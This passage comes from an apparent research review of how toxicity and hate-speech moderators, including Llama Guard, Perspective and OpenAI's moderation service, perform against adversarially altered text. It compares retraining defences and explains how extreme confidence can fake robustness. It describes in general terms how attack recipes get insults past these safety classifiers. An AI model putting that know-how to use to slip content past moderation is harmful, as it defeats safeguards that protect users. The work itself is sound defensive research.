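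The tweet-derived harmless texts caused fewer false alarms for every moderator, so shared training data can't explain all of the difference. A large effect doesn't require shared data either, since Llama Guard's miss rate rose by more percentage points than detoxify's on both sets. But shared data does make the comparison on Jigsaw comments unfair to detoxify. A test that ranks moderators should use proxies that have as little as possible in common with any of them, or several proxies with different training data.

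### Hate speech written by language models

Shen and colleagues also tested detectors on text that no recipe had altered. They had six language models write about 34 groups of people, then labelled the output themselves. Two researchers read each text, and a third settled disagreements. Agreement was high (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.846). The final set, HateBenchSet, contains 3,641 hateful and 4,197 non-hateful texts.

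Before the test, they adopted the United Nations' definition of hate speech. From the most downloaded detectors on Hugging Face, they kept the four whose published definitions agreed with it. They added four widely used detectors that also fit the definition, including Perspective API and OpenAI's moderation service. This screening makes the miss rates easier to interpret than TaeBench's, although two similar definitions can still lead to different decisions on a borderline text.

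The false positive rates in the table are calculated from the published precision and recall. F1 here is the average of two F1 scores, one for hateful text and one for the rest.

| Detector | Hateful texts missed | Other texts flagged | F1, text by GPT-3.5 | F1, text by GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | 10.4% | 19% | 0.905 | 0.658 |
| HSBERT | 10.5% | 31% | 0.813 | 0.606 |
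| Perspective API | 13.3% | 22% | 0.878 | 0.621 |
| detoxify (original) | 14.2% | 28% | 0.782 | 0.598 |
| LFTW (Meta) | 15.5% | 19% | 0.844 | 0.710 |
| BERT-HateXplain | 18.6% | 30% | 0.773 | 0.613 |
| TweetHate | 19.2% | 8% | 0.840 | 0.824 |
| detoxify (unbiased) | 24.0% | 29% | 0.700 | 0.584 |

OpenAI's moderation service had the lowest miss rate, at 10.4%, but TweetHate had the highest overall F1 because it raised far fewer false alarms. OpenAI's miss rate was less than half that of text-moderation-007 on Jigsaw seeds. The texts differ in many ways, but some of that gap probably comes from testing a moderator on the kind of material it is meant to catch.

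The last two columns show that every detector did worse on text by GPT-4 than on text by GPT-3.5, most of them by a wide margin. From this, Shen and colleagues draw their main warning, that existing detectors are unable to identify the hate speech of more capable models. But their figures imply that Perspective caught a slightly larger share of GPT-4's hate speech, and that its F1 score fell because it flagged more than half of GPT-4's harmless texts. It correctly passed 81.5% of GPT-3.5's harmless texts but only 46.3% of GPT-4's. Given those shares and the number of texts in each class, its F1 scores are possible only if it caught about 94% of GPT-3.5's hateful texts and about 98% of GPT-4's.

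This reading fits the paper's explanation of the drop, which is that GPT-4 often used profanity for emphasis. Profanity appeared in 53% of GPT-4's harmless texts, compared with 17% of GPT-3.5's. A detector that depends on loaded words will flag an enthusiastic compliment that contains a swear word.

Most detectors did even worse on text written by people. Perspective's F1 fell from 0.821 on the machine-written texts to 0.679 on a collection of posts from Reddit, Twitter and YouTube, and the F1 of OpenAI's moderation service fell from 0.852 to 0.632. Results also varied with the group a text was about. On the machine-written texts, Perspective's F1 ranged from 0.667 for texts about gay people to 0.933 for texts about Christians. A single miss rate for a whole benchmark, such as those for TaeBench, would hide these differences.

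### Which of the tested systems remain, and what replaced them

TaeBench's results, which Zhu and colleagues published in April 2025, describe older systems. OpenAI's replacement for one of them, text-moderation-007, is dated September 26, 2024, according to OpenAI's *Omni moderation information for developers*. OpenAI shut down text-moderation-007 on October 27, 2025, according to *Deprecations*, its list of retired models, so nobody can now repeat that test through OpenAI's public service. The same is probably true of the tested NeMo setup, which used GPT-3.5-turbo to make its decisions. OpenAI scheduled that model for shutdown on October 23, 2026, and by mid-November no longer listed it among upcoming shutdowns.

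The two open models are easier to find. Unitary's *unbiased toxic roberta* page still offered the detoxify model in July 2026, and developers had updated the project's code that January. Fireworks AI's *Llama Guard 7B* page listed that model as ready to use in June 2026, although Cloudflare had marked its copy as deprecated in 2025. Because anyone can keep a copy of an open model, researchers can still check these two sets of results. Most new projects would presumably choose a later version. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* lists the 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4 as the company's latest safeguard model.

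TaeBench's figures can't be applied to these successors. Llama Guard 2 differs from the first version, and Llama Guard 4 is newer and larger than both, so even Furniturewala and Zubiaga's results only hint at how it would perform. OpenAI's *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* reports that omni-moderation, the successor to text-moderation-007, improved on the old model by 42% in an internal test across 40 languages. That test measured performance across languages, so it doesn't show whether the new model recognises an insult after a recipe has changed a word. Yang and colleagues' results for newer moderators suggest that the problem may not have gone away.

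Omni-moderation could be tested on TaeBench for free, within OpenAI's rate limits, but the two may define toxicity differently. OpenAI's harassment category covers "harassing language towards any target", so a crude tweet that isn't aimed at anyone might be labeled toxic in TaeBench but not flagged by the moderator. A result would also need a date and a model version. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model and warns that policies based on its scores may need recalibrating, so a miss rate measured in one month may not hold a few months later.

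## Does training on filtered examples make a moderator more robust?

Developers can use the altered insults that a moderator misses to retrain it. In adversarial training, they add adversarial examples with their correct labels to the ordinary training data. Bespalov and colleagues describe the goal as finding the classifier F that minimises

E[ L(F(x), y) + λ·L(F(x′), y) ].

Here L is the loss, which measures how far the classifier's output is from the correct label y. E is the average over the training data, x′ is the altered version of x, and λ sets how much the altered text counts.

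Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024) explain in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* that the most common way to train on altered texts is to attack a classifier once after ordinary training, add the resulting texts to the data and train again. Ideally, developers would search for the most damaging alteration of every text throughout training, but that takes too long.

Both terms in the formula use the same label y, so an altered text keeps its seed's label. If a recipe turns "incompetent idiots" into "capable geeks", the classifier learns to label praise as toxic. Filtering should help by removing such texts before training.

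### The same classifier with and without filtering

To isolate the effect of filtering, Zhu and colleagues trained DistilBERT and detoxify on three versions of the Jigsaw training set, which has 1.48 million comments. One version had no adversarial text, one added a random sample of unfiltered toxic adversarial examples, and one added the same number of filtered examples from TaeBench (197,734, according to the paper's dataset statistics).

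Two other versions used TaeBench+, which adds only 1,510 benign adversarial examples to the Jigsaw training data. For the "balanced" version, the team used about 131 copies of each benign example to match the number of toxic ones.

| Model and added training text | Toxic adversarial texts missed | Benign adversarial texts flagged | Balanced accuracy | F1 on ordinary Jigsaw text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
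| DistilBERT, none | 74.99% | 56.38% | 34.31% | 81.38% |
| DistilBERT, unfiltered | 16.55% | 76.31% | 53.57% | 79.24% |
| DistilBERT, TaeBench | 14.58% | 75.05% | 55.19% | 80.41% |
| DistilBERT, TaeBench+ | 12.66% | 65.52% | 60.91% | 81.87% |
| DistilBERT, balanced TaeBench+ | 16.29% | 53.02% | 65.35% | 82.04% |
| detoxify, none | 54.28% | 1.59% | 72.07% | 84.04% |
| detoxify, unfiltered | 22.92% | 23.81% | 76.63% | 82.61% |
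| detoxify, TaeBench | 23.25% | 23.02% | 76.87% | 82.82% |
| detoxify, TaeBench+ | 22.80% | 20.63% | 78.29% | 82.95% |
| detoxify, balanced TaeBench+ | 22.92% | 3.97% | 86.55% | 82.39% |

Training on unfiltered text lowered DistilBERT's miss rate by 58 percentage points, and filtering the text lowered it by another two. For detoxify, the filtered text did very slightly worse than the unfiltered text. Zhu and colleagues report one result for each version and don't say how much the results vary when they repeat the training, so both differences between filtered and unfiltered text could be due to chance. Filtering also raised DistilBERT's F1 on ordinary comments by about one point.

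Filtering may have done so little because the unfiltered pool was already fairly clean. If annotators' ratings of the whole pool apply to the training texts, about 22,700 of the unfiltered examples and 11,500 of the filtered ones were mislabeled, in a training set of almost 1.7 million texts. Filtering would probably matter more for a pool with more harmless text, such as one generated against a stronger classifier. The two-point gain may not come from better labels, because if the random sample contained duplicates, the unfiltered training set also had fewer distinct texts.

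Another possible explanation for the large gain from adding any adversarial text is the higher share of toxic examples in the training data. The ordinary training data contain 71,273 toxic comments, a little under 5% of the total. Adding 197,734 texts labelled toxic raises that share to 16%, which could make a classifier more likely to call any text toxic. Zhu and colleagues don't report results for a classifier trained with the same number of extra, unaltered toxic comments, which would show how much of the gain depends on the alterations.

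The starting points also make the gains look larger than most developers should expect. The DistilBERT model is close to a copy of one of the proxies, so TaeBench's texts had already fooled a nearly identical model. The released version of detoxify missed only about 36% of TaeBench's test texts, compared with 54.28% for the version that Zhu and colleagues trained without adversarial text. Training on TaeBench lowered the miss rate by about 31 points relative to their version, but by only about 13 points relative to the released one.

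### More false alarms, and how benign examples reduce them

Training on toxic adversarial examples alone made both models flag more harmless altered text, probably because every altered text in the training data was labeled "toxic". Recipes leave traces such as misspellings and odd synonyms, and a classifier can lower its loss by treating these traces as signs of toxicity. This shortcut also works on TaeBench's toxic test texts, because the same recipes produced them.

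Harmless texts with the same traces make the shortcut less useful. With balanced TaeBench+, DistilBERT missed 16.29% of the toxic texts and flagged 53.02% of the harmless ones, both lower than when it was trained without adversarial text. Answering "toxic" more often could not have lowered both rates, so DistilBERT must have learned something more useful. This is better evidence for adversarial training than the fall in the miss rate alone. However, DistilBERT still flagged more than half of the harmless altered texts, and repeating 1,510 examples 131 times may have led it to memorise some of them.

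Detoxify's false positive rate seems to have almost recovered, falling from 23.02% to 3.97%, but it was probably measured on only 126 texts. According to the paper, both models' rates come from the Jigsaw part of TaeBench+, which has 1,575 harmless test texts. No whole number of texts out of 1,575 gives 23.02% or 3.97%, but 29 out of 126 and 5 out of 126 do. All five of detoxify's rates fit a set of 126 texts, which is the number of harmless test texts made from tweets.

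Results from the released version of detoxify support the same conclusion. That version flagged 81.27% of the harmless Jigsaw texts but only 2.38% of the harmless texts from tweets, and 1.59% is much closer to the tweet figure. DistilBERT's rates are consistent with a set of 1,575 texts, not 126. The two models' false positive rates therefore can't be compared, and 3.97% is not evidence that detoxify handles harmless Jigsaw texts well.

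If the set did contain 126 texts, the number flagged rose from two to 29 after training on TaeBench, then fell to five with the balanced version. Those changes are too large to be chance. But five out of 126 is compatible with a true rate of about 2% to 9%, so it is unclear whether balancing removed all the extra false alarms. Training on filtered rather than unfiltered text improved this measure by one tweet.

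The side effects on ordinary text were small. No version lowered F1 on the Jigsaw test comments by more than about two points. DistilBERT's F1 was slightly higher with TaeBench+ than without adversarial text, while Detoxify's was one to two points lower in every version. However, F1 can stay about the same even when the balance between misses and false alarms changes.

### A test that resembles the training data

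The test set passed through the same filter as the TaeBench training set, which gives the version trained on filtered text an advantage. The unfiltered sample presumably included toxic texts that the filter would have discarded. Learning from them might help against real abuse, but the test can't measure this because it contains no such texts.

The filter's mistakes also appear in both the training and test sets, so a model scores higher on the test if it has learned to flag the kinds of harmless text that the filter mislabels. People would have to label a test set that includes some of the discarded texts to show whether filtering improves a moderator by more or less than two points.

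Zhu and colleagues describe the improvement as robustness against "unseen attacks", but they don't mention holding out any recipe. As far as the paper explains, the test texts are new because they come from different seeds. The same 25 recipes and proxies produced the training texts, so a classifier that has learned to recognise "knucklehead" in a training comment can use this in a test comment.

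TaeBench records the recipe used to generate each text, so a developer could exclude some recipes from training and test on the texts they generated. Excluding one recipe would not be enough, since 20 of the 25 are variants of ToxicTrap. A harder test would exclude every recipe that makes a certain type of change, such as misspelling words.

### ToxicTrap against retrained classifiers

Bespalov and colleagues used a more demanding test. After retraining a classifier, they ran the attack again to search for remaining weaknesses. They trained some versions on examples from one ToxicTrap recipe, and another on examples from the five recipes they had adapted from other researchers, with no ToxicTrap examples.

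| Target model | Adversarial training | Attack success rate | Average queries | Average share of words changed | F1 on ordinary text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comments, toxic or benign | None | 99.27% | 47.62 | 6.76% | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw comments, toxic or benign | One ToxicTrap recipe | 60.28% | 103.54 | 13.03% | 0.823 |
| Jigsaw comments, several labels | None | 98.75% | 49.38 | 6.96% | 0.587 |
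| Jigsaw comments, several labels | One ToxicTrap recipe | 71.70% | 91.08 | 11.84% | 0.594 |
| Tweets, three classes | None | 72.23% | 48.04 | 19.43% | 0.730 |
| Tweets, three classes | One ToxicTrap recipe | 11.17% | 74.71 | 33.07% | 0.738 |
| Tweets, three classes | Five other recipes | 6.08% | 77.91 | 33.24% | 0.685 |

Adversarial training helped every classifier, but the two trained on Jigsaw comments still failed most of the time. The classifier in the first row is a DistilBERT model trained on the same comments as the one in Zhu and colleagues' TaeBench experiment. After adversarial training, it failed against 60% of new attacks, whereas theirs missed 15% of stored texts. The figures aren't strictly comparable because the adversarial training examples differed, but much of the gap probably arises because one test searched for new attacks and the other used stored texts. A developer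 who tests a retrained moderator only on stored texts is therefore likely to overestimate its robustness.

The version trained on five other recipes did best on tweets, which Bespalov and colleagues present as robustness to an attack it was not trained on. But the components of that attack had already appeared in its training. Their adapted TextBugger uses the same four types of character change as ToxicTrap and takes synonyms from the same word embedding, choosing from the five nearest words while ToxicTrap chooses from 20. The version trained on five recipes also had more adversarial examples than the others, so the result doesn't show that variety matters more than quantity.

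Its F1 on ordinary tweets fell from 0.730 to 0.685, and its recall, averaged over the three classes, fell from 0.710 to 0.641. These drops would matter less to a moderator if the model had mainly begun to confuse hateful tweets with offensive ones, since both count as toxic, but the averages don't show which errors increased. Bespalov and colleagues recommend training on one recipe by default.

They did not have people check the successful attacks on the retrained classifiers. Those attacks changed more words, and so may have removed the toxicity more often. If so, some of the remaining successes are false, and the retrained classifiers are more robust than the table suggests.

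### No gain on film reviews

Morris and colleagues found no significant gain in a similar experiment. They attacked 9,595 film reviews from the MR training set with TextFooler and with TFAdjusted, a version with stricter constraints. TextFooler produced 7,382 adversarial examples and TFAdjusted only 825. They added each set to a separate copy of the original data, then trained five BERT models on each enlarged dataset and five on the original. Each model started from a different random point and trained for ten epochs, or passes through the data. They then ran both attacks again on 1,000 test reviews.

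Neither set changed robustness significantly. The 7,382 loose examples slightly lowered accuracy on ordinary reviews, while the 825 strict ones slightly raised it. This result and TaeBench's F1 scores for DistilBERT both suggest that better examples do less harm to accuracy on ordinary text. However, the team did not test 825 loose examples, so the experiment can't separate the effect of quality from that of quantity.

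Robustness varied considerably between starting points and between epochs of the same training run. Morris and colleagues suggest that this variation explains why Jin and colleagues' TextFooler study reported a gain, since it may have trained only one model on each dataset. The two-point advantage of filtered text in TaeBench could also be due to chance. Chance is a much less plausible explanation for the fall from 72% to 11% on tweets, or for the improvements in all three of ToxicTrap's target models.

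The direction of the attacks may account for part of the disagreement. An attack on a toxicity classifier always pushes it towards "benign", so a classifier can resist by leaning towards "toxic" when a text looks altered. Attacks on film-review classifiers push in both directions, so leaning towards "positive" or "negative" would help with some reviews and hurt with others. The false alarms in TaeBench are consistent with this explanation. Bespalov and colleagues could test it by attacking harmless seeds too, but they report attacks only on toxic ones.

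Vocabulary may also matter. A toxic comment often depends on one loaded word with a limited number of substitutes, and a classifier can learn many of them from examples. A film reviewer can express an opinion with almost any adjective or verb, so many substitutes remain after a classifier has learned one set. ToxicTrap's main recipe also misspells words, which TextFooler doesn't do, and common misspellings may be easier to learn than synonyms. None of these studies varied these factors one at a time.

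### When extreme confidence imitates robustness

Rerunning an attack is a harder test than using stored text, but a classifier can look robust because the search failed to find attacks that would work. If changing a word barely changes the classifier's confidence, greedy search can't identify which words matter.

A classifier computes a raw score l for each label and converts these scores into probabilities:

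P(c) = exp(l_c / T) / Σ exp(lᵢ / T).

The temperature, T, is normally 1. Suppose that "toxic" has a score of 2 and "benign" a score of 0, and that deleting a word lowers the first score to 1. At T = 1, the probability of "toxic" falls from 88% to 73%, so the search can detect that the word matters. At T = 0.1, it falls from almost exactly 100% to 99.995%. Changing the temperature doesn't change the label, so the classifier still makes the same mistakes.

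Raina and colleagues tested this with DeBERTa, a language model, on the film reviews that Morris and colleagues used. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy after each attack, so a higher figure means fewer attacks succeeded.

| Version of the classifier | DeepWordBug | TextFooler | PWWS | BAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 20.11% | 17.82% | 20.42% | 31.39% |
| Same classifier, confidence artificially raised | 65.60% | 54.35% | 59.29% | 37.71% |
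| Same classifier, confidence corrected before the attack | 21.64% | 17.82% | 20.45% | 31.39% |
| Trained on DeepWordBug examples | 37.43% | 22.36% | 26.11% | 34.74% |
| Trained at a temperature of 200 | 35.18% | 26.83% | 31.49% | 35.83% |

Changing only the classifier's confidence tripled its apparent robustness to three of the four attacks. When the team set the confidence with a sensible temperature, chosen on separate validation data, the attacks again found about as many mistakes as before. The same problem can arise by accident, as it did when one published adversarial training method produced a classifier that was almost always about 100% confident. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack dropped from 56.54% to 18.36% once the team corrected its confidence.

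This could affect the ToxicTrap results, because Bespalov and colleagues don't report correcting their models' confidence before attacking them again. In their opening example, the retrained classifier gave the altered sentence a toxicity score of 86.84%. That score is not extreme, but one example is weak evidence about the rest. The problem doesn't affect TaeBench's miss rates, because testing stored texts involves no search.

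Adding adversarial text to the training data had a smaller but apparently real effect. Training on DeepWordBug's examples raised accuracy by about 17 percentage points against DeepWordBug and by three to six points against the other attacks. Raina and colleagues report the same figures in a comparison made after correcting the models' confidence. A gain of three to six points against TextFooler could easily fall within the variation that Morris and colleagues saw between training runs.

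Training at a high temperature did better against the three attacks neither version had learned from, and it requires no adversarial examples. It pushes the raw scores for different labels further apart, so a small alteration is less likely to change the label. Accuracy on unaltered reviews was 87.55%, about one point lower than with ordinary training. Raina and colleagues tested the method on several tasks, but not on toxicity, so a comparison with TaeBench training would be useful.

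### Switching off attention heads

Furniturewala and Zubiaga propose a defence that doesn't require retraining. BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, each have 144 attention heads, which combine information from different words in a text. The researchers switched off one head at a time and checked whether the classifier did better on texts that had already fooled it. They then left the two most harmful heads switched off.

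They compared this with two kinds of adversarial training, one that adds altered texts to the data and one that, during training, alters the numbers representing each word. The table gives accuracy for RoBERTa.

| Defence | Jigsaw, unaltered | Jigsaw, adversarial | ToxiGen, unaltered | ToxiGen, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.45% | 0.00% | 86.24% | 0.00% |
| Two heads switched off | 93.89% | 73.14% | 85.52% | 29.78% |
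| Training on altered word numbers | 94.89% | 69.01% | 86.90% | 38.67% |
| Training on altered text | 83.56% | 59.09% | 86.48% | 58.89% |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga conclude that switching off heads works best on Jigsaw comments and adding adversarial text works best on ToxiGen. The Jigsaw result is misleading for a moderator, because most of the adversarial texts were harmless comments that the attack had made the classifier flag. The team attacked 7,400 comments, only 583 of them toxic, and succeeded on 2,415, so at least 76% of the successes were harmless. Labelling every comment benign would be correct for at least 76% of the adversarial texts and 92% of the unaltered comments, which is about as accurate as the classifier with two heads switched off.

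The paper's tests suggest that the defence moves RoBERTa towards that rule. Switching off the two heads lowered accuracy by 1.67 percentage points when 10% of the test comments were toxic, and by 36.88 points when 90% were. These figures imply that the share of ordinary toxic comments the classifier missed rose by about 41 points, while the share of harmless comments it wrongly flagged fell by about three. The researchers describe the heads as detectors of toxic text. Switching them off may reduce over-blocking, but it would be a poor way to catch altered insults.

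The ToxiGen comparison is more relevant because toxic texts made up nearly half of RoBERTa's adversarial set. On ToxiGen, adding altered text worked about twice as well as switching off heads and slightly improved accuracy on unaltered text. Training on altered word numbers was unstable on Jigsaw. RoBERTa's adversarial accuracy fell from 69.01% after one epoch to 12.40% after the next, and the table shows only the best epoch.

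### Training on newly written toxic text

Developers can also train a moderator on toxic text that a model writes from scratch. *ToxiGAN* (Li, Fillies and Paschke, 2026) trains a separate generator for each class of toxic text. A language model supplies neutral sentences, and training alternates between making the generated text differ more in meaning from those sentences and making it harder to distinguish from real posts.

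To test the method, Li and colleagues replaced half of the labelled training data in each of four hate speech datasets with generated text. They report that their method had the best average F1 of those they compared. F1 on these datasets measures how well a classifier recognises hate speech when real examples are scarce, not whether it recognises an insult after an attack recipe has altered it. The generated text's labels also need checking, as they do in TaeBench, because moving a sentence away from neutral text doesn't guarantee that it is toxic.

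The design includes a comparison that would help to interpret TaeBench's results. Instead of adding generated text, it repeats real toxic posts until the training set reaches the same size. If DistilBERT missed far fewer altered insults after training on the repeated posts, much of the gain that Zhu and colleagues attribute to adversarial examples would come from training on more toxic text.
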